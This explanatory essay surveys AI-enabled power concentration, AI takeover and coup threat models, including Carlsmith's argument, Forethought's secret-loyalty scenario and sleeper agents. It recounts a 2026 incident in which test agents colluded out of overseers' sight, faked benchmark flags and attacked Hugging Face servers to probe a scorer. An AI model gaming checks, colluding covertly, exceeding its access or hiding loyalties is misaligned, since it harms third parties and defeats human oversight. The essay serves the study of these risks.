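# Concentration of power as a catastrophic AI risk, and the safeguards proposed against it

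## What concentration of power means and how AI could cause a catastrophe

Power becomes concentrated when it passes from many actors to one or a few. This is an old and familiar problem. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. AI safety researchers worry that AI could take this further and let one person, company, government or AI system gain so much power that nobody else could check it.

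Several accounts of AI catastrophe end with AI systems or a small group holding disproportionate power. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity in pursuit of goals that people did not intend. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI to seize a state illegitimately. Other accounts do not end with a particular group or system taking power. These include an engineered pandemic and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. It is therefore debatable whether disproportionate power is the mechanism common to AI catastrophes or one route among several, and some people argue that limiting control of AI to a few actors would protect against the other routes. A related practical question is whether independent evaluation, traceable authorisation, limits on high-impact actions and legal accountability would prevent a catastrophe.

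### Power, concentration and entrenchment

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) broaden this to an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Their definition also covers outcomes that nobody resists. A laboratory that develops a new drug has power in this sense, and so does a government that conscripts people against their will.

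A person can also have one kind of power without having others. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. It gives the example of a powerful FBI bureaucrat who might struggle to become very rich or famous. One kind of power can help someone gain another, as when a businessman backs a politician, but the exchange is imperfect. The post also gives a reason why AI might change this. Anyone who wanted to seize or hold power has needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, that cooperation is no longer necessary.

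Power becomes disproportionate when it exceeds everyone else's by so much that others can no longer check or reverse its use. It becomes entrenched when, in addition, nobody can contest or undo the concentration itself. A dictator may hold disproportionate power over a country for thirty years without entrenching it, if others can compete for power again after he dies.

Nobody holds disproportionate power over the whole world today. 80,000 Hours notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. The inputs to AI are much more concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of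 the world's AI computing capacity. Market shares of this size give a company leverage over its customers, but we can't infer from them whether it could defy a court or a government.

Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for scenarios that meet three conditions together:

1. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power.
2. The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
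3. The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A person or group can acquire power through unequal access to AI models, or to the chips and data centres that run them. They can also acquire it through something that multiplies the effect of AI, such as a security service that a government already controls. A lead in models may grow slowly, grow quickly if AI systems begin to improve AI systems, or appear instantly if somebody hacks a system or makes it loyal to one person.

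Concentration of power may disempower other people politically, economically or militarily. A single actor that controls the AI systems through which people get their information may also limit what they can know.

Stead and Hobbs list several ways power could become entrenched, most of which remove something that has unseated rulers in the past. Heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, but loyal AI systems could replace those people. Ordinary people have had leverage because rulers needed their labour and military service, which automation could make unnecessary. Rival countries and companies have forced changes of leadership, but a self-reinforcing lead in AI might leave them permanently behind. Values change as leaders die and generations pass, whereas the values developers build into AI systems might persist. Finally,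 a society may come to depend so heavily on AI that it has no alternative left.

A company could gain power through AI without meeting the second and third conditions of the definition. In a hypothetical case, a freight company gets early use of an AI model that plans shipping routes far better than its competitors can. Within a year it carries half the cargo in its region, and exporters resent its prices but pay them. The first condition holds because AI has brought the company power. The second does not, because people in the region still vote, work and go to court much as before. The third does not hold either, because the company's position isn't entrenched. A rival may soon license an equally good model, and a competition authority may break the company up.

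Even a group that captured a state in an AI-enabled coup might fall far short of the extreme case, which Stead and Hobbs describe as the disempowerment of most people worldwide. 80,000 Hours uses a similar threshold, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. It points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all of those decisions today.

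Other researchers use the term more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, defines "power centralization" as any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Its example is three large AI companies that hold a critical mass of data and sell it to a government for surveillance. The freight company could well qualify under this definition. Because the definition is so broad, expert concern about power centralization is weak evidence about the extreme risk.

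### Three endpoints

A catastrophe can be enormous and still leave people able to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes. Human extinction means that no humans remain alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may remain numerous and prosperous.

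These outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if scattered populations survived, and a collapse that lasted centuries might still be reversible. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why recovery would remain impossible, not just show that the damage would be severe.

Sienicki and Sienicki also set out how the probabilities fit together. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three, given that the catastrophe has happened. Then:

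P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The first term shrinks if people prevent catastrophes or become better at surviving them. The second covers endpoints reached without a catastrophe, such as a slow transfer of decisions to machines that people later find they cannot reverse. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it, so it does not show how likely these outcomes are. It is useful as a reminder of the second term, which a safeguard that works only against sudden disasters would not reduce.

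People can be disempowered without any other actor gaining power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that AI can make people lose control just by causing enough disruption, even if no AI gains control. Whether rule by one entrenched human would disempower humanity depends on the definition. Some humans would still be steering civilisation, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be spread among people for humanity to count as having it. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, such rule would count as disempowerment because most people would have lost their power, regardless of who held it.

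### Four sources of catastrophic risk

The earlier *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by four sources, including malicious use and an AI race. Malicious use is deliberate, as when a terrorist group uses AI to design a pathogen. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them, although this is in nobody's interest.

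Organisational failure covers accidents, which can happen without competition or malice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one such accident at OpenAI, where researchers cleaning up code reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model. The model had been learning to write uplifting text, but overnight it began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The remaining source of risk, rogue AI, comes from the systems themselves, which may pursue goals that conflict with human interests and may seek power or deceive people in the process.

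Hendrycks and colleagues put concentration of power under malicious use instead of giving it a category of its own. They reason that governments that fear terrorists with AI might turn to intense surveillance and keep the technology in the hands of a trusted minority. That reaction could go too far and produce a totalitarian regime, which AI would then help to keep in place. The concern with power also appears under the AI race, where people cede control to machines, and under rogue AI, where machines seek it. Because the categories sort risks by how they start, they do not show whether different risks later lead to the same outcome.

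The more recent *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, instead divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy.

### AI agents and permission to act

A language model by itself produces text. An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it choose a step, carry it out with a tool, observe the result and choose again, often without a person approving each step. What an agent can do depends as much on its permissions (the tools, accounts and records people have given it access to) as on its capability (how well it plans and executes). Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a model with read-only access to a database, which cannot directly change a record however capable it is. An agent called ChaosGPT,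 by contrast, was free to act but lacked the ability to do much. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that an open-source project instructed it in 2023 to "destroy humanity", and it gathered material on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets.

Limiting an AI system's permissions doesn't fully prevent harm, because people may act on the advice of a system that has no tools. Adding tools can also change how a model behaves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying models do as chatbots. A model that tests as safe in a chatbot may therefore be unsafe as an agent, and developers have to make the prompts, tools and surroundings safe as well as the model.

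### Four safeguards in layers

Independent evaluation before deployment means that people outside the developer test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its protections hold. Traceable authorisation means keeping records that let an outsider follow an AI system's action back to the person who permitted it. Limits on high-impact actions block an AI system from taking steps whose harm would be large, widespread or hard to reverse, or require further approval for them. Legal accountability makes developers, operators and officials liable for the harm their systems cause.

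No one expects any of these protections to be perfect, which is why safety engineers arrange protections in layers. Hendrycks and colleagues explain this with the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer has holes, but in different places, so that one layer can stop what another misses. If two checks each miss one dangerous action in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one action in a hundred gets past both. If both checks rely on the same flawed test, they miss the same actions, and one in ten still gets through.

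The benefit thus comes more from the differences between layers than from their number. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that checks which share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together, so people should investigate whether checks are independent instead of inferring it from their number. Concentrated power makes this harder, because an actor with authority can target the safeguards. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that power-seeking people in such positions would remove protections that became inconvenient. Engineers call a single event that disables several protections a common-cause failure. For example, if one office appoints the evaluators, keeps the records, sets the limits and directs the prosecutors, whoever captures that office defeats all four safeguards at once.

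## The argument that disproportionate power is the common mechanism

Permanently harming eight billion people is hard when they want to prevent it. When something goes badly wrong, people arrest the culprit, switch off the machine, treat the sick and rebuild. A catastrophe that ended in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment would have to overcome all these responses. On the view that disproportionate power is the common mechanism, this could happen only if some actor, human or machine, had already become too powerful for anyone else to check. Accounts of AI catastrophe would then differ in who the actor is and how it gained power, but they would share this decisive step.

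Few people state this view outright, but Shu and Wei (2026) come close in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. They write that many apparently different AI safety concerns converge on one problem, in which decision-making builds up in a single place until its authority outgrows the institutions around it. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a related point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He reasoned that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds will decide almost everything. He added that nobody can yet choose those minds' values, because nobody has solved the alignment problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. His remark about control covers a takeover by either the companies' owners or the models.

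Other researchers defend parts of the view, usually without claiming that it covers every catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's power-seeking argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument about machines premise by premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers whether six things will be true by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are:

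1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as science, military strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
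4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for instance more than $1 trillion between them.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of all six premises being true at about 5 per cent and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable. Some of the instability comes from multiplying six probabilities together. Raising the probability of each premise, given the earlier ones, from 60 to 75 per cent raises the result from just under 5 per cent to about 18 per cent.

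The argument depends on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Suppose developers train a system to prove as many theorems as possible. Having more computers and staying switched on would both help it. The goal has nothing to do with people, but people might turn the system off or take back the computers, so a plan that prevents this would lead to more theorems. If the system is good enough at planning, it may find that plan.

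Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary accidents, such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, which can do terrible damage but only passively. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, as a capable system that seeks power would. Someone who believes in the common mechanism can infer that harm stays bounded when no powerful actor is behind it, because people eventually contain whatever does not resist them. This inference is reasonable for a meltdown but weaker for a virus, which spreads without any plan.

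Carlsmith makes a narrower claim. He says his worry is one of many, and that AI could cause existential catastrophes in other ways. He also focuses less than some other authors on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world. His fifth premise concerns power-seeking in aggregate, so thousands of unrelated AI systems could together disempower humanity without any one of them becoming dominant. That would transfer power from people to machines without necessarily concentrating it in one or a few hands.

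The step from intelligence to power is also open to dispute. People sometimes point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Critics also dispute that having a goal leads an AI system to seek power. Sharadin argues that extreme power is generally no better a means to a goal than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity has costs. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply that these costs would be small for a system far superior to people. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals. A system asked to organise one enjoyable evening can make little use of a country's entire electricity supply, but one asked to maximise pleasure everywhere and for ever could always use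 more.

The other objection is that advanced AI may act on competing habits acquired in training, with no single goal behind them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training selects habits because they are useful, and gaining power is often useful. They also expect any system that counts as generally intelligent to be able to plan. They claim only that the power-seeking argument is credible given current research, and think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

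### Takeover by AI and takeover by people

The argument for a common mechanism applies more broadly if people who use AI to seize power follow much the same steps as AI systems that seize it for themselves. The table compares the two.

| Step | AI takeover | Human takeover using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems surpass people at strategy, hacking and weapons design | The same |
| Motive | Training gives the systems goals that nobody intended | A leader or small group wants power |
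| Obedience | The systems stop obeying the people in charge of them | The systems obey the group, openly or secretly |
| Concealment | The systems hide their goals until people can no longer stop them | The group hides its plans, or hides a loyalty inside the systems |
| Seizure | The systems take control of institutions and weapons | The systems do so on the group's behalf |
| Result | People cannot check the AI systems | Nobody else can check the group |

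A takeover by people using AI and a takeover by AI itself would require the same capabilities and look much alike from outside, so some precautions work against both. An auditor who searches a model for hidden goals might find a secret loyalty to the chief executive, and good security makes it harder for anyone to tamper with training. The motives differ, however, and a human group needs AI systems that follow its orders, while an AI takeover requires systems that disobey people. The threat of prison can also deter human plotters, but it may not deter an AI.

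A human coup that relied on AI could also become an AI takeover. Most people would oppose a coup, so a plotter could not easily employ people to supervise the AI systems carrying it out. He would have to trust the systems with great power and hope that they handed it back. If they had goals of their own, they might keep it, or leave him in office as a figurehead while that was useful to them.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the same structure among states. No authority stands above states today. A state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could put itself at the top of a hierarchy. If the superintelligence escaped that state's control, it might take that position instead.

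It is uncertain whether a lead in AI would bring that much power. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, which would remove the nuclear threat that keeps the strongest states in check. Rendall and colleagues also report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures. Others expect rivals to steal the technology before the leader can make much use of it. If these sceptics are right, other countries could resist even a leader that is far ahead in AI.

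### The alignment and misuse dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the usual remedy for AI takeover, making AI systems do what people want (alignment), could lead to a different catastrophe. They define AGI as AI that is superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, and they assume it is capable enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned AGI has reason to take power for itself, while an aligned one pursues the goals of whoever controls it, which gives that person the ability to dominate everyone else. They doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power. Giving many people access would not solve the problem, because any one of them might try to subjugate the rest.

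This is good support for a common mechanism, since it suggests that solving the alignment problem might change only who ends up in control. But both halves of the dilemma start from an AGI that can already dominate humanity, so they show what might follow from such power without showing that every AI catastrophe requires it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the dilemma as a trade-off whose severity depends on the technique and the setting, and they think an alignment method could in principle avoid making misuse easier. But they also think that many current techniques, and the improvements they foresee, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

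More recent evidence shows that the trade-off is not universal. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) generated about 18,000 documents illustrating the principles in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They then trained small add-on modules on these documents. With the modules, open models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, resisted harmful requests better and misbehaved less in tests of misalignment. However, the main model they studied also refused harmless requests more often, by 10 to 18 percentage points.

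The experiment is less reassuring about concentrated power. The modules protect against people who send requests to a model that somebody else runs. The operator can turn the modules' strength up or down, so they don't restrain an operator who wants to misuse the model.

### Irreversible decisions and disempowerment spirals

Disproportionate power is not the only idea that might unify the various accounts of catastrophe. Shu and Wei, although they write about concentration, propose that AI safety is fundamentally about who can make decisions that nobody can undo. They measure an AI system's control by multiplying four quantities:

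control = rate of decisions × average impact × reach × share that takes effect without real review

Reach is the number of places where a decision takes effect. The last quantity is the fraction of decisions that the system can carry out without anyone else being able to reverse them in substance. A system that only gives advice scores zero on this last quantity, so it has no control in this sense, however many people consult it.

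Control can build up without anyone seizing it, through steps that each look sensible to the people who take them. In Shu and Wei's model, organisations send tasks to whichever system offers the best quality for its cost and fits best with their existing work. Each new task improves the fit, as staff leave and other software comes to rely on the system, so organisations send it still more tasks.

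Shu and Wei also show how rare errors add up. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such action is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With an error rate of one in 100,000 and 100,000 actions, the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent. This part of the model does not depend on concentration, because a hundred companies whose systems take 1,000 actions each would produce the same figure as one company whose system takes all 100,000. An irreversible loss could therefore occur even if power is widely spread, which makes controlling irreversibility a real alternative to the common-mechanism view.

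Shu and Wei propose that AI systems should have no authority to carry out irreversible decisions, no direct control over critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters, and almost no ability to expand their own permissions without outside approval. They present a theorem that these three boundaries keep the greatest control in human hands. The proof explains why each boundary would limit an AI system's control, but it does not show that this limit must be lower than the level of control people have. The theorem also doesn't limit how much control one person can have, so a single official could approve every irreversible decision without violating any of the boundaries. Shu and Wei present no data and say that others would need to calibrate their work with studies of particular sectors.

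The essay *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* addresses a different question, which is why people don't just stop something once it gets bad enough. It proposes a feedback loop in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang that intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police becomes harder to fight, which allows it to intimidate and corrupt more people. Similarly, HIV destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

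A response can fail because people cannot notice a problem and work out what to do, cannot carry out the plan, or cannot cooperate. The spiral passes a critical threshold when the remaining capacity to respond falls below what is needed to contain the threat. This usually happens well before the final collapse, so the essay recommends putting more effort into catching problems early and less into analysing how the last stage would go.

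An AI takeover fits this description, because the AI system gains resources while people lose them. The essay extends the idea to misuse and to breakdowns of trust between countries. It concedes that it has no tight argument that most existential risks work this way, and says the best objection is probably that humanity never had much capacity to respond.

A spiral can occur without anyone gaining power in the way a dictator does, as in the case of HIV. The idea of spirals therefore covers more cases than disproportionate power does, but it gives less guidance on what to do because many things can weaken a society.

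### Whether the claim is circular

The claim that disproportionate power is the common mechanism behind catastrophes may fit every case only because of how its supporters define power. If power is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, then a saboteur who deliberately destroys a dam had the power to destroy it, and the same is true of every deliberate catastrophe. Accidents do not fit this definition, since nobody favoured the outcome, but a defender of the claim could say that whoever caused an accident must have had the power to cause it. The claim would then be true of any conceivable catastrophe and would not help to prevent one.

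Permanent human disempowerment raises a similar difficulty. It is by definition a loss of power, so we learn nothing new by finding that power is involved. Carlsmith handles this well by using separate premises for the claim that humanity loses power and the claim that this loss is a catastrophe.

The claim becomes informative if it says something about the order of events:

1. Before the catastrophe, an actor gained power that others could no longer check.
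2. If others had still been able to check that power, the catastrophe would not have happened.

Either condition could fail. The saboteur does not meet the first, because a single guard could have stopped him until he set off the explosives. A president who replaced the army with AI-controlled weapons that obey only him and then starved a rebellious province would meet the first condition. He would also meet the second if soldiers, courts or neighbouring states would have stopped him while they still could.

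Applying the first condition fairly means looking at what others were able to do at the time, such as arresting people, cutting off electricity or refusing orders. It would be circular to conclude that nobody could stop the actor because nobody did. If a government could have shut down a dangerous system and chose not to, it made a terrible mistake, but it had not yet lost the ability to check the system. An engineered pandemic is the most obvious possible counterexample to the claim, because the police might always have been able to arrest its makers.

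### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

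OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way in under a week, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

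Within hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat by generating the flags without breaking into anything. But they had concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would check how they obtained each flag. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had not implemented the check they were trying to get round.

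At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. According to METR and Redwood Research, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents.

This resembles what one would expect from Carlsmith's argument. The agents had a narrow goal unrelated to Hugging Face, and gaining access to its servers was a means to that goal. Together, they also achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

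### Christiano's reading and a sceptical one

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, regards the incident as a serious warning. He discussed the risk of AI takeover in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026. In the text of the lectures, which he and Wiblin published, he describes a takeover as a situation of disproportionate power, in which anyone who tried to stop the AI systems, even the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

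Christiano sees a high risk of such a takeover within three years. According to the summary introducing the published lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano's own earlier comments in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* were more measured. He said that this and similar incidents did "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might do irreversible harm.

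His second lecture explained why an attempt might succeed. Christiano expects companies to automate AI research, which could produce billions of AI agents that surpass the best humans at almost everything. To show how fast AI is improving, he cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI systems had completed fewer than 2 per cent of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and were now completing around 40 per cent. The third lecture covered remedies, including shared safety standards, international coordination and slowing down.

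The probabilities attributed to Christiano are for different events. He said the chance of takeover would be something like even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the real figure is much lower because they won't. Infobae reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also quotes a one in three chance that AI capable of overthrowing the government exists within a year if nobody slows down. That is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and such a system might never attempt it. Christiano says that such numbers are subjective opinions and are not based on a quantitative model.

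Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating whenever it went undetected, so the models learned to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The writers compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something breaks. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. They think attention to rogue AI distracts from the more obvious danger of people misusing these tools.

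The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Christiano also traces the behaviour to training that rewards high scores, but he sees this as the reason to worry. He argues that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A takeover would not require volition in any deep sense, because a system can be dangerous simply by having learned to remove obstacles to a high score. The two sides disagree about how far the behaviour would extend to released models and larger goals. The comparison with prototypes fits most of the agents, since about 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, although OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block its use for hacking.

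The incident does not meet the first condition of the testable claim. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, including the ability to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, but not power that others could not check. Their activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. The incident is evidence that AI systems may cooperate to gain access they do not have, which is an early step in Carlsmith's argument, but it is not evidence about his fifth premise, that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because this was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

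## The argument that people will use AI to seize power

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Someone who wanted power might order AI systems to carry out attacks like that. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI that surpasses the best human experts would allow a very small group, or even one person, to take over a state. They think this could happen in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the people who run leading AI companies.

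The argument starts from an old check on power, which is that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to obey. In 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third official carried out the order, so refusal doesn't always stop a ruler, but it can slow him down and alert everyone else. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government lost so much support across society that it handed power back.

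AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could lead to a coup: AI systems may be openly loyal to one leader, they may be secretly loyal to someone, or a few people may have sole access to the most powerful systems.

### Open loyalty to one leader

An AI system has a singular loyalty if its developers openly build it to put the orders of one person or office above the law. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to use AI that follows the law. But it describes how an army could end up with such systems without anyone planning a coup. In its scenario, tensions with a rival country rise, and the army hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow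 both the law and his orders, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict.

His demand would look normal because military AI today only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but he was not confident that its wording would rule out a robot army programmed to obey the president.

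Robots that judged the law for themselves would bring other problems. They might refuse a lawful order during a war, and they would often know less about the situation than a human soldier. Someone could give them false information, or justify a coup to them with a legal loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Forethought still wants military AI to refuse some orders, and proposes that nobody should command enough of these systems to stage a coup.

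A president also has a reason not to build a personally loyal army, because doing so sets a precedent for the next president, who may be an opponent. George Washington and most of his successors chose not to seek a third term, which shows that powerful people sometimes accept limits for the sake of the system. However, concern about precedent would do little to deter a leader who does not intend to have a successor.

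The risk that the AI would keep the power for itself might also deter a plotter. Davidson replies that this risk deters only plotters who know their systems are unreliable, and that those whose systems merely seem obedient would go ahead anyway. He accepts that coups would become more tempting if researchers solved the alignment problem and everyone knew it.

A plotter would also have to guess how the systems would react to an order to carry out the coup. Forethought thinks armies are unlikely to train AI specifically to take part in coups, but systems trained to obey ordinary orders might obey this one too. A plotter who guessed wrong would expose himself, so the uncertainty gives some protection, though less if he has advanced AI that can help him assess how loyal the systems are.

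### Hidden loyalty passed from model to model

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve others. A head of state may not need one, since he can claim openly that government systems should obey him. The chief executive of an AI company has no such claim over an army, so Forethought considers people in that position the likeliest to use secret loyalties. It describes a process with four steps:

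1. A company automates its research, so that AI systems do the work of building each new model.
2. The chief executive has these systems build a loyalty to him into the next model.
3. That model helps to build later ones and gives them the same loyalty.
4. Governments and defence contractors adopt the later models, or use them to design military systems.

A hidden loyalty could have passed through several generations of models by the time an army tests its new robots, without anyone in the army or at the contractor knowing about it. Automation would make the loyalty easier to hide, because building a model currently takes many engineers, any of whom might notice something wrong and report it.

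Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. In April 2025, Forethought described this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover. It also distinguished a secret loyalty from a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in a few preselected situations. A secretly loyal model would have to advance someone's interests in situations that nobody had foreseen. The sleeper agent experiments do not show that a hidden disposition could guide a coup.

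A secret loyalty might also fail to pass from one model to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model has a 90 per cent chance of acquiring the loyalty intact and without anyone noticing, and that the chances are independent. The loyalty would then have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five handovers. More capable models might pass it on more reliably, but tools for finding it would improve too. Forethought is mainly concerned that the company would have better AI than its auditors and might deny them access to the model's internal workings. It therefore recommends thorough audits for secret loyalties, preferably by outsiders.

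### Exclusive access and the size of the AI workforce

Even if no army or government adopts disloyal AI, a few people might gain sole use of systems that are far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuading people and planning. To show how much power this could bring, Forethought estimates how many AI workers one company could run. It supposes that by 2030 the company has enough chips to perform about 10^23 operations a second, and that AI gets as much done with each operation as a human brain does. Estimates of the brain's own speed run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. The calculation is then:

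copies = 10^23 ÷ operations per second of one human brain

Each copy of an AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times the roughly 1,800 hours the average American worker puts in.

| Assumed speed of a human brain | Copies running at once | Equivalent in human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 operations a second | 1 million | about 5 million |
| 10^15 operations a second | 100 million | about 500 million |
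| 10^13 operations a second | 10 billion | about 50 billion |

This range is wide entirely because of uncertainty about the brain. The result depends even more on AI matching the brain's efficiency, which Forethought assumes but does not predict. If AI needed a thousand times as many operations to do the same work, the company could run a thousand copies instead of a million. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all of this computing power to run copies at human speed. It could run them ten times faster, but then it could run only a tenth as many.

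Forethought concludes that such a workforce could put far more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. This is clearly true at the top of the range. At the bottom, 5 million workers would be only a quarter of the roughly 20 million people working in research and development worldwide, although far fewer people work on any one of these subjects. Forethought adds that AI workers may also be more skilled, which could raise their output tenfold or more. But more labour does not always produce proportionally more results, because work such as missile testing can be limited by shared facilities.

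### Whether rivals could keep up

Forethought accepts that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. The danger from exclusive access therefore depends on the plotters having much greater capabilities than everyone else.

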